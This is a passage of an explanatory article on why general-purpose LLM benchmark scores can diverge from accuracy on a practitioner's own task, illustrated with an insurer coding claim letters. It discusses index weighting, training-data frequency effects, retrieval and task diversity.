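# Why general-purpose LLM benchmarks can diverge from performance on a practitioner's own narrow tasks

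## What a benchmark score says and what a practitioner needs to know

People usually compare large language models using *benchmarks*, each a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. The items may be exam questions, software bugs or office assignments. Developers publish the results when they release a model, and companies consult them when they choose one. But a high score does not guarantee good work on a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its own employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its capability index.

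Suppose a regional insurer receives 1,000 claim letters a day. A clerk reads each letter and assigns it one of 60 codes, which determines which team handles the claim. The insurer has built up its own codes over the years. For example, a burst pipe in the policyholder's flat has one code, and a leak from the flat above has another. The insurer wants a model to assign the codes, and would let it work without a clerk's check if it got at least 95% of letters right. This is the insurer's *own task*, meaning the specific, repeated work a practitioner wants a model to do, with its real inputs and its own standard of success.

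### From test items to a headline score

For one benchmark the arithmetic is short. Testers run the model on every item and work out the share it gets right. On some benchmarks a program does the marking, for instance by running a test suite on the model's code. On others a second language model, or a person, marks the answer against a list of criteria. Readers of a launch announcement or a league table mostly see a *headline score*, the single figure that someone publishes for a model, on one benchmark or averaged over several. In the averaged case the formula is

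H(m) = Σᵢ wᵢ × aₘ(tᵢ)

Here m is the model, the tᵢ are the benchmark tasks the publisher chose, aₘ(tᵢ) is the model's accuracy on task tᵢ, and the wᵢ are weights that add up to 1.

The insurer instead needs to know aₘ(t*), the model's accuracy on the insurer's own letters, t*. The letters are not among the chosen tasks, so their weight in the sum is zero. H(m) is informative about aₘ(t*) only to the extent that models that do well on the chosen tasks also do well on the letters. Computing H(m) more carefully cannot establish whether they do.

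A prominent current example is the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and publishes rankings. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Multi-week business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
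| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode | Changes to open-source software | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench | Tasks at a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Command-line tasks in five scientific domains | 15% |
| Science | CritPt (hard subset) | Research-level physics problems | 10% |
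| General | AA-Omniscience | 3,000 knowledge questions, with separate credit for not making answers up | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

A ten-point gain on FrontierCode raises a model's index score by 1.5 points. The same gain on AutomationBench-AA raises it by only half a point, although that benchmark, which has models work through email, spreadsheets and customer-support software, is perhaps the nearest of the nine to sorting letters. Some of the aₘ(tᵢ) values also measure something other than simple accuracy. AA-Briefcase enters as an Elo rating, which is computed from head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts it by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 counts as 0.5. On AutomationBench-AA, a model scores zero for any task in which it breaks a guardrail, however much of the work it finished.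 The suite is mainly in English and mainly text. The firm considers the index the most useful existing synthesis for comparing models, but acknowledges that it "may not apply directly to every use case".

The firm's indexes for particular professions show how much a score depends on the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* uses largely the same benchmarks, reweighted by how often each capability comes up in a field's work. AutomationBench-AA makes up 5% of the general index but 35% of the one for strategy and operations, and the legal index leaves out the coding benchmarks altogether. An insurer would probably look at the finance and accounting index, which would suit it better than the general one but still describes a whole field. None of its components has a model read a policyholder's letter and pick one of 60 codes.

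Averaging is not the only way to arrive at a single figure. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index by a statistical fit, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is then

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope reflects how widely the benchmark's items vary in difficulty. The fit makes it possible to compare models that never sat the same tests, and a model earns a higher figure by doing well on harder benchmarks. Ho and colleagues say outright that no single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities; they use one for simplicity, and it works as well as it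 does because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. The insurer's difficulty remains. To predict accuracy on the letters from C, it would need values of D and α for the letters, and nobody can estimate those without testing some models on the letters.

A benchmark score is an uncertain measure even of how a model would do on similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the exact questions in the set, from *generalised accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The difference between two models can be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalised accuracy, because an estimate of the latter has to allow for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers picked. This adds considerable uncertainty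 in short tests. If a model passes half the tasks at a single attempt on a 66-task benchmark, the length of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the estimate of its generalised accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each task, which narrows the margin somewhat but does not add new tasks. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to questions similar to those in the benchmark, and the claim letters may not be similar enough.

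Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, considers it safe to infer only that a model that solves a benchmark can generally do similar tasks. He adds that people who infer a little more than this are seldom wrong at present, since coding agents are useful for plenty of work that does not obviously resemble benchmark tasks, perhaps because AI companies train on far more kinds of task than outsiders see. His colleague Tom Adamczewski points out that nobody can say exactly which tasks count as similar. Sorting claim letters involves short documents, which models handle very well, but it also involves a private classification scheme with 60 overlapping categories. A reader can't tell from the benchmark's description which of these features matters more.

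*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators record whether each candidate benchmark directly measures what they want to evaluate, is conceptually related to it, or predicts outcomes that depend on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published this guidance as the joint advice of nine countries and the European Union. For the insurer, no public benchmark is a direct measure, and AutomationBench-AA is at best conceptually related. A claim that some benchmark predicts accuracy on the letters would need to be supported by several models' results on both.

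### Level, order and gain

People use benchmarks to answer three different questions, and much confusion comes from treating them as one. The *level question* is whether a model is good enough for the job. The *order question* is which of two models is better at it. The *gain question* is whether a new release will be enough of an improvement on the model already in use to justify switching. Suppose the insurer is choosing between models A and B, and A's developer then releases a successor to A. All the figures below are invented, and the headline score is a plain average of the four categories.

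| | Model A | Model B | Successor to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | 60 | 66 | 60 |
| Coding | 80 | 64 | 92 |
| Science | 75 | 60 | 87 |
| General | 65 | 66 | 65 |
| Headline score | 70 | 64 | 76 |
| Insurer's letters, % correct | 88 | 91 | 88 |

Neither model is accurate enough for the insurer, which can tolerate 50 misdirected letters a day. Model A, at 88% correct, would send 120 a day to the wrong team, and B would send 90. Nobody could have worked this out from their headline scores of 70 and 64. A low headline score doesn't rule a model out either. If the insurer had ten clear-cut codes instead of 60, a model with a headline score of 40 might sort 97% of the letters correctly. Scores depend on how hard a benchmark's makers chose to make it, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that makers often calibrate their tests to register progress over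 earlier models, without reference to how well a human does the work.

The headline score puts A six points ahead, but that lead comes entirely from coding and science, and B is better at the letters. Averaging only the knowledge-work and general rows would put B ahead, 66 to 62.5. Such reversals also happen among real models. Before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's index. But Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on Epoch's separate index for software engineering, as Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The differences are small, and a software team that relied on the overall index would not have gone far wrong, but it would have picked the model with the weaker record on its own kind of work.

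There is good evidence that models' rankings carry over from one dataset to another better than their scores do. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes a series of results from image recognition, where the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures was the standard benchmark for years. Models that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on other datasets too. Researchers then built ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures that matched ImageNet in size but was otherwise as different as they could make it, and trained the main network designs of the period on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, but their accuracies differed, as they generally do even between similar datasets. This is somewhat encouraging for someone choosing a language model. But the ImageNot experiment compared designs trained on the same pictures, whereas two commercial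 language models also differ in their training data, and the insurer has to compare them as they are.

The successor in the table has a headline score six points higher than A's, because coding and science each rose by 12, but it shows no gain in sorting the insurer's letters. Checking the insurer's instructions against the new model would not have been worth the time it took. A release could also be much better at sorting the letters but barely raise the published score if the benchmark is *saturated*, meaning that the leading models all score near the top.

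A benchmark can be a good guide to one of these questions and useless for another. A reader who saw only the knowledge-work row of the table would rank A and B correctly and rightly expect no improvement from the successor, but would not know that the actual accuracies were 88% and 91%. Conversely, if two models sorted 96% and 97% of the letters correctly, a test could rank them in the wrong order and still correctly show that both exceeded the insurer's standard.

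### Training, and where the two quantities come apart

A model can be strong at one task and middling at another largely because of how it was trained. In *pretraining*, the first and broadest stage, a developer trains the model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of general writing and code, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, whenever a prediction is off. Most of the model's knowledge of the world comes from this stage. In *post-training*, which covers everything after that, the developer trains the model further using worked examples, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are scored, and it becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

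Reinforcement learning trains a model in an *RL environment*, a simulated setting with tasks and automatic scoring. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the firms that build environments for them. One example they give is a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model must turn raw data into a table of revenue by region, and a grader compares the result with a reference solution. Another is a software repository with a known bug, where the grader runs the tests. The first environments were for mathematics and coding, and those for routine office work are now a fast-growing category. Developers mainly use environments for training, but the same ones can also serve as benchmarks, so a model's training and test material are less clearly separated than practice and test questions are in a school examination.

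H(m) can differ from aₘ(t*) for several reasons. One is *coverage*, meaning how much of the training data contains the facts, formats and procedures that a task needs. The insurer's 60 codes presumably appear in none of it. Another is *task diversity*, meaning how many kinds of task the training contained and how much they differ, which affects how well a model handles an unfamiliar task. Developers may also engage in *benchmark-targeted training*, choosing data or tasks because they resemble a benchmark, without using its test items. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) raises the possibility that developers with fewer resources concentrate on a few central areas such as coding and neglect many less central ones that are worth a great deal of money. Averaging can also hide a weakness in the category a buyer cares about, because strength in another category can make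 up for it. Finally, the task itself may differ at work. A benchmark item is usually complete and has a settled answer, while a claim letter may be a crooked scan that has a page missing and describes two incidents, and some mistakes in handling it may cost the insurer far more than others.

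## How the amount of relevant training data affects performance on a task

A language model learns facts and procedures more reliably when they appear often in its training text. One may appear a million times and another once or never. A model can therefore do well on a benchmark that its training data covers thoroughly and badly on a task that the data barely covers. Researchers first measured this effect in detail in 2022, on models that are weak by today's standards. Larger models, step-by-step reasoning and access to documents have since reduced the effect but not eliminated it.

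### How a model learns from repetition

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. If a passage about the poet Dante's birthplace continues with "Florence" and the model gave that word a low probability, training adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Adjustments for other passages can undo part of this change. When thousands of documents connect Dante with Florence, the adjustments add up, and the model can name the city when asked. The model may retain almost nothing about a minor poet's birthplace if only one document mentions it. Models also depend on repeated examples to learn formats, such as the layout of an invoice, and procedures, such as sorting a list.

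Most things in the training text are rare. Word frequencies, for example, roughly follow Zipf's law, so a few words account for a large share of all occurrences and a great many appear only a few times each. These rare items make up the *long tail*. A model takes longer during training to encounter them often enough, so it learns them late, if at all.

Model size also matters, because a model's weights, or *parameters*, can store only a limited amount of information. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates of between two and four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. General principles don't determine the year a particular museum opened, so the model has to store it, which takes about nine bits even within a plausible range of years. Li describes a frequency cutoff below which a model loses facts. A larger model has a lower cutoff, so it retains rarer facts.

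### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how the number of relevant training documents affects a model's performance on factual questions. They used software that recognises named people, places and things to identify those mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. They then had models answer two standard question sets from memory, one of trivia and one of search-engine questions.

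BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. The other models tested showed the same trend. The document counts were rough. In a manually checked sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

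Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of documents grew tenfold. This is called a log-linear relationship, and it has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of relevant documents, a is the accuracy with a single document, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. For BLOOM, b comes to about 10 points, since accuracy rose by some 30 points over three tenfold steps.

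For illustration, if a were 40% and b were 10 points, a task with 100,000 relevant documents would have an accuracy of 40 + 10 × 5 = 90%, and a task with 100 would have an accuracy of 40 + 10 × 2 = 60%. Doubling the documents for the rarer task would add only about 3 points. Closing the 30-point gap would take 1,000 times as many documents.

Under the formula, two models can also tie on a benchmark and differ on someone's own task. Suppose a second model has a = 60% and b = 5 points. On a benchmark whose questions each have about 10,000 relevant documents, both models score 80%. On a task with 100 relevant documents, the original model scores 60% and the second scores 70%. The trivia questions that Kandpal and colleagues used mostly concern things that appear between 100 and 100,000 times in the training text, so an overall score on them is a poor guide to performance on much rarer topics.

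Accuracy cannot go above 100% or below 0%, so a straight line can describe only the middle of the range. The formula also gives no value when n is zero, which matters for the insurer's codes.

Collecting more web text does little to improve coverage of rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training datasets that different groups had assembled in different ways, and the rank correlations between their counts of relevant documents ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Facts that were rare in one dataset were generally rare in the others.

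The log-linear pattern also appears in image models. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 34 models that either classify and retrieve images or generate them from a description. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training datasets and found that performance on a concept rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its frequency. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets. They also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. Accuracy on this test was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, although the more capable models lost less.

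### Common and rare versions of the same task

A model's accuracy at multiplication can vary with how often the numbers appear in its training text, even though the same method works for any pair of numbers. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter open model whose training text is public. They gave it two worked examples and asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. It got 35.9% right on average. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the tenth of numbers that appeared most often in the training text than for the tenth that appeared least often. Accuracy differed by more than 20 points even between 23 and 24.

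Where the model averaged 88.2%, the gap was only 16.8 points. It nearly vanished when the model converted decades into years, which only requires writing a zero after the number. So frequency mattered least for the procedures the model carried out most reliably.

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) studied when during training a model's accuracy starts to correlate with how often the terms in a question appear in its training data. They trained 16 models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on public text in a fixed order, saved 154 snapshots of each, and ran arithmetic and trivia tests on the snapshots. Small models mostly failed regardless of frequency, so their accuracy showed little correlation with it. Models with at least 2.8 billion parameters improved on common terms first. Their correlation appeared after 65,000 training steps, about 45% of the way through,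 and for multiplication the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers kept widening.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, on common tasks paired with rare ones of about the same complexity.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message in a letter-shifting cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
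| Join one letter from each word in a list | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | 9/5 × x + 32 | 33% | 7/5 × x + 31 | 0% |
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Convert English into a play language | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant | 13% |

The common formula appears often because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the rare one has no special use. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. It mentions ascending and descending numerical order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways, at 82% and 80%.

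The task in the last row of the table is the most similar to a company's in-house procedure. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay". The researchers invented a variant that adds "-uv" instead, which presumably appeared nowhere in GPT-4's training text. Their prompt explained the rule and gave an example, but GPT-4's accuracy was still only a third of its accuracy on Pig Latin. Explaining the unfamiliar rule clearly did not make up for the lack of training examples.

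### Facts and procedures

A document that demonstrates a procedure can help with far more questions than a document that states a fact. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) examined this difference in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They took 5 million documents from the models' training data and estimated how much each had influenced the models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. Measuring influence exactly would mean retraining the model without each document in turn, so they approximated the effect of retraining mathematically.

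The 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For the mathematical questions, they contained the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, although a search of the sample found answers to some of the steps in less influential documents.

The documents that influenced answers to the mathematical questions tended to demonstrate the method. For all 20 questions that asked the larger model for the slope of a line between two points, the top 100 documents included some that set out the calculation in code or a formula. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the others, but there was little such overlap between factual questions.

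Coverage of a fact therefore depends on how often that fact appears in the training data, while coverage of a procedure depends on how often any example of it appears, whatever the particular numbers or names. A model may sort a claim letter well without having seen it before, because it has seen a great deal of text in which people classify documents. But some procedures are also rare in training data, as GPT-4's difficulty with second letters and a shift of 2 shows. GPT-J's multiplication shows that a weak model may have learned a procedure only for familiar inputs.

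Ruis and colleagues could analyse only a small sample of the training text and only simple mathematics. They acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents that the sample missed, but consider this unlikely because the influential documents were so plainly relevant to the method for solving the problems. Each document's influence was also limited to one type of problem, so examples of slope calculations did not generally help with arithmetic.

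### Is frequency the cause?

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether models do worse on questions with few relevant training documents because those questions are harder. Five annotators had answered each of the search-engine questions with the relevant text in front of them, and the researchers compared each annotator's answers with those of the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in models.

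The researchers then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a large web dataset. They picked 100 trivia questions at each level of document count, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the remaining data. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The two models differed little on questions that originally had few, because the first model had also done poorly on those. The deletions removed about 30% of the dataset and so shortened the second training run. This probably explains some of the drop, but not why it was concentrated in questions that originally had many relevant documents.

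This is good evidence that relevant documents cause a model to answer factual questions correctly. It is weaker evidence for the log-linear formula, because the researchers removed all the relevant documents and did not test what happens when only a tenth or a hundredth of them remain. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) varied their data by degrees. They found that training text closer in vocabulary to a set of benchmarks raised scores on those benchmarks, but they found no such trend on four others.

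The other evidence is mostly correlational. Udandarao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that models do better on common concepts merely because the training data contains near-copies of the test images. The log-linear trend remained when they tested a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. *Pythia* holds the training text and model design constant, which removes many possible confounders, but its link between frequency and accuracy in arithmetic and trivia is still a correlation. The results of Razeghi and colleagues and of McCoy and colleagues are also correlational, although differences in task difficulty can't easily explain them. For example, GPT-4 decoded 76% of messages encoded with a shift of 3 but only 2% of those with a shift of 2, which is no more complicated. The evidence on procedures therefore comes from closely matched comparisons,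 and the evidence on facts also includes an experiment.

### What larger models and reasoning have changed

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated how BLOOM's accuracy on questions about rare facts improved with model size. They estimated that a model would need between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ parameters to do well on these questions (the paper gives both figures). BLOOM has fewer than 2 × 10¹¹. Models have since improved far more than this extrapolation suggested.

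Li gives the example of a Chinese university's annual hacking contest. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized the contest but made up the names of its challenges. Nine months later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real challenges from a single year, and by April 2026 several models could list challenges from multiple years.

Li asked many models 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Among 93 models of known size, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The gain from newer models of a given size was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers have, however, learned to fit much more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters. On some widely used benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023.

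A small recent model can match a large older one on a reasoning benchmark and still lack many of the obscure facts that the large one can supply. This could matter a lot to a team that wants a model to answer questions about minor historical figures from memory, but hardly at all to one that wants it to tidy spreadsheets.

A model can fail to produce a fact that it has stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and had it supply the rest. To test recall, they asked ordinary questions in different wordings and from both directions, for example where a band first played and which band first played at that venue.

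GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Popularity, which the researchers measured by visits to the Wikipedia page, had little effect on storage but a large effect on recall.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most popular fifth of pages | Least popular fifth of pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
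| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |

Letting the model reason before it answered narrowed the recall gap to 12.5 points, even though the questions required no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve what it has already stored. Models designed to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored.

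Calderon and colleagues attribute the problem to recall, while Li attributes it to storage. The two accounts are compatible because the studies used facts of very different rarity. Calderon and colleagues used facts from Wikipedia, and even its unpopular pages are part of a source that developers probably favour when they choose training data. Li's hardest questions concern facts such as the research field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations, and even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer those reliably. Size also strongly affected storage among the smaller models that Calderon and colleagues tested. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters had failed to store 85% of the Wikipedia facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion.

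Benchmarks of factual knowledge may therefore understate the problem. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for instance, includes a test of answering from memory that only uses questions whose answers are supported by Wikipedia, so that it covers facts models have probably encountered. This is sensible if the aim is to measure recall, but the score doesn't indicate whether a model knows facts that appear in only a handful of trade newsletters.

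A model can learn something about an item that appears only once in its training data. *LUMOS* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about such items, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy was 54% with 7 billion parameters and 68% with 32 billion. However, recognising the right answer in a list is easier than producing it, and the models still did worse on rare items than on common ones when they reasoned step by step.

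When a model has not learned a rare fact, it may give a wrong answer with great confidence. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines such errors in two families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For common facts, the correct answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among the possible next tokens. For rare facts, it typically ranked between 16th and 42nd, and in over a third of cases it was outside the top 100. These figures do not measure how often such errors occur, but they suggest that asking a model this small to try again would seldom produce a rare fact.

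Reasoning has helped more with rare procedures. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of their tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It joined the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and the second letters with 99.9%. It also did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the cipher, the formula, the play language and the sorting task.

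Some of the difference came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it sorted the list better into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. On the cipher and letter-joining tasks, it also used far more reasoning tokens for the rare versions, even where its accuracy was the same. So an unfamiliar procedure may cost more to run even when the results are just as good. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so a practitioner today would probably need even harder tasks to see a difference in accuracy.

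### Retrieval as a substitute for coverage

A model doesn't need to have stored a fact if the prompt contains it. *Retrieval* means searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues tested it on the GPT-Neo family of open models, starting with an ideal case in which they supplied a 300-word passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts, and the models did better on rare questions than on common ones, reversing the usual pattern. People had also done better on the rare questions, probably because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler when the text is available.

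They then replaced the ideal passage with the top three results of an ordinary keyword search of Wikipedia. Accuracy improved regardless of how many relevant documents the training data contained, and the models no longer did especially badly on rare facts. The search was slightly less likely to find the right passage for a rare fact, so accuracy still depended somewhat on a fact's frequency.

Retrieval seems to work better for missing information than for missing skill. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested very small models, with around 150 million parameters, on pairs of sentences in which one sentence misused a word. Accuracy was lower for rare words than for frequent ones, and the drop was largest on tests of the word's meaning. A simple form of retrieval improved almost every model's results on meaning but not on grammar. Current models are much larger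 and may not share this weakness in grammar. However, GPT-4 had similar trouble with the invented play language, applying the rule badly even though it was given the rule.

### The insurer's 60 codes

No public text contains the insurer's codes, so n is zero for their definitions and the log-linear formula does not apply. If the insurer asked for the code number of a leak from the flat above without including the definitions in the prompt, a model would have nothing to recall, and it could not work out the number by reasoning because code numbers are arbitrary. The top model on a benchmark would therefore do no better than the weakest.

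The obvious approach is to put all 60 definitions in the prompt. The model then has to read a letter, work out what happened and match it to a definition. Its training data probably covers all of this well, since the web is full of letters, descriptions of water damage and examples of people sorting documents into categories. Knowing more obscure facts helps a model on the knowledge questions in the Artificial Analysis index, but it would help the insurer little. A cheaper model that reads carefully and follows definitions might sort the letters just as well.

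A model is most likely to have difficulty where the insurer's distinctions differ from common usage. Many people would call both a burst pipe in the policyholder's flat and a leak from the flat above "water damage", and a model may tend to group them together too. The results for o1 suggest that a reasoning model can follow an unfamiliar rule in clear cases but is more likely to make mistakes in hard ones, such as when a letter doesn't make clear where the water came from.

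A few such codes could make the model too inaccurate for the insurer, even if it handles the other codes very well. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of letters fall under codes that match ordinary usage, and that the model gets 97% of those right but only 60% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 60% = 93.3%, which is below the 95% that the insurer requires.

The insurer could also train a model on letters that its clerks have already coded. The model would then have relevant examples to learn from, but this training data would have a long tail as well. A common code might have thousands of past letters, while one that comes up twice a month would have 24 for each year of records. *The Devil is in the Tails* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar problem with a model trained to sort software security fixes by the type of weakness they repair. Its overall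 accuracy was 73.1%, but it scored 88.5% on a type that made up 15.8% of the data and 11.1% on a type that made up 1.3%. Across three software tasks, including this one, training methods that give rare categories more weight raised accuracy by at most 1.4%.

That model was much weaker than current ones, and a current model with the definitions in its prompt should depend less on the number of past examples. But the overall figure of 73.1% did not show the failure on the rare type. Rare types can also be serious. Of the 25 weaknesses ranked most dangerous in a 2022 list, 14 were among the infrequent types in the data. The insurer could similarly reach 95% overall while sending nearly every letter under its rarest codes to the wrong team.

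## How the variety of training tasks affects performance on unfamiliar tasks

No developer has trained a model on the insurer's 60 codes, yet a current model with the definitions in its prompt would probably sort most of the letters correctly. This is *transfer*, improvement on one task as a result of training on others. How well transfer works depends partly on how varied the training tasks were. If they were few and alike, a model can do well in training by learning each one separately, which helps little with a new task.

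### Memorising tasks or learning a method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this choice in small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. They used an artificial problem, linear regression, because it let them set the number of training tasks exactly and calculate the best possible answers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The model saw a series of inputs x, each also a list of eight numbers, together with their answers

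y = w · x + noise

where w · x means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The model had to predict each answer from the examples before it, up to a total of 16. To do so it had to adapt to the examples in front of it without any change to its weights. This is *in-context learning*, and a user relies on it when showing a chatbot a few coded letters and asking it to code another.

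The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks at random, trained a model on those alone, and then tested it on newly drawn tasks. They compared its predictions with two ideal strategies. The first assumes that every task is one of the training tasks. It averages their predictions, giving training task i a weight proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of that task's squared errors on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. The second strategy, ridge regression, assumes that w could be any list of numbers and estimates it from the examples.

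A simplified case with one number per task shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks were "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the new task is "multiply by 3". The model is given two examples, in which 1 gives 3 and 2 gives 6. On these examples, the squared errors add up to 5 for multiplying by 2 and 20 for multiplying by 5. With the study's noise variance of 0.25, the first strategy puts practically all its weight on multiplying by 2, so it predicts 20 for an input of 10. Ridge regression estimates the multiplier by dividing the sum of inputs times answers, 15, by the sum of squared inputs plus the noise variance, 5.25. The result is about 2.86, so it predicts 28.6, close to the correct 30.

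With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved as if they were using the first strategy, doing as well as possible on the tasks they had trained on and badly on new ones. With more tasks, they gradually moved away from this strategy. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, they solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression, even though memorising the training tasks would have given them a lower training error.

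Above the threshold, extra examples of the same tasks brought the model closer to ridge regression, but below it they mostly pushed the model towards memorising, which made it worse at new tasks. If something similar holds for language models, adding more data of the same few kinds could make a model worse at other tasks.

The threshold was lower for a smaller transformer, at 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, which suggests that a model that can memorise more needs more variety before it stops memorising. Lengthening the lists from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32 roughly doubled the threshold each time, although the range of possible tasks grew exponentially. A model therefore doesn't need to see anywhere near every possible task. Raventós and colleagues are cautious about applying this to language, because nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks and count them.

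### The number of tasks and their spread

Raventós and colleagues drew their tasks at random, so a larger set of tasks was also more varied. But a developer could build 10,000 environments that all teach a model to edit spreadsheets. In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) proved a result that uses separate variables for the number of tasks and their variety.

They assume that all tasks share a *representation*, a function that turns an input into a few useful numbers. Each task then has its own simple rule for turning those numbers into an answer. A learner works out the representation from the training tasks and afterwards learns the new task's rule from some examples of it. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its error on the new task, beyond the minimum that no learner could avoid, is at most

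(1/ν) × √((C(H) + t × C(F)) / (n × t)) + √(C(F) / m)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | Number of training tasks |
| n | Number of examples of each training task |
| m | Number of examples of the new task |
| C(H) | Complexity of the possible representations, which governs how much data it takes to find the right one |
| C(F) | Complexity of the possible task-specific rules |
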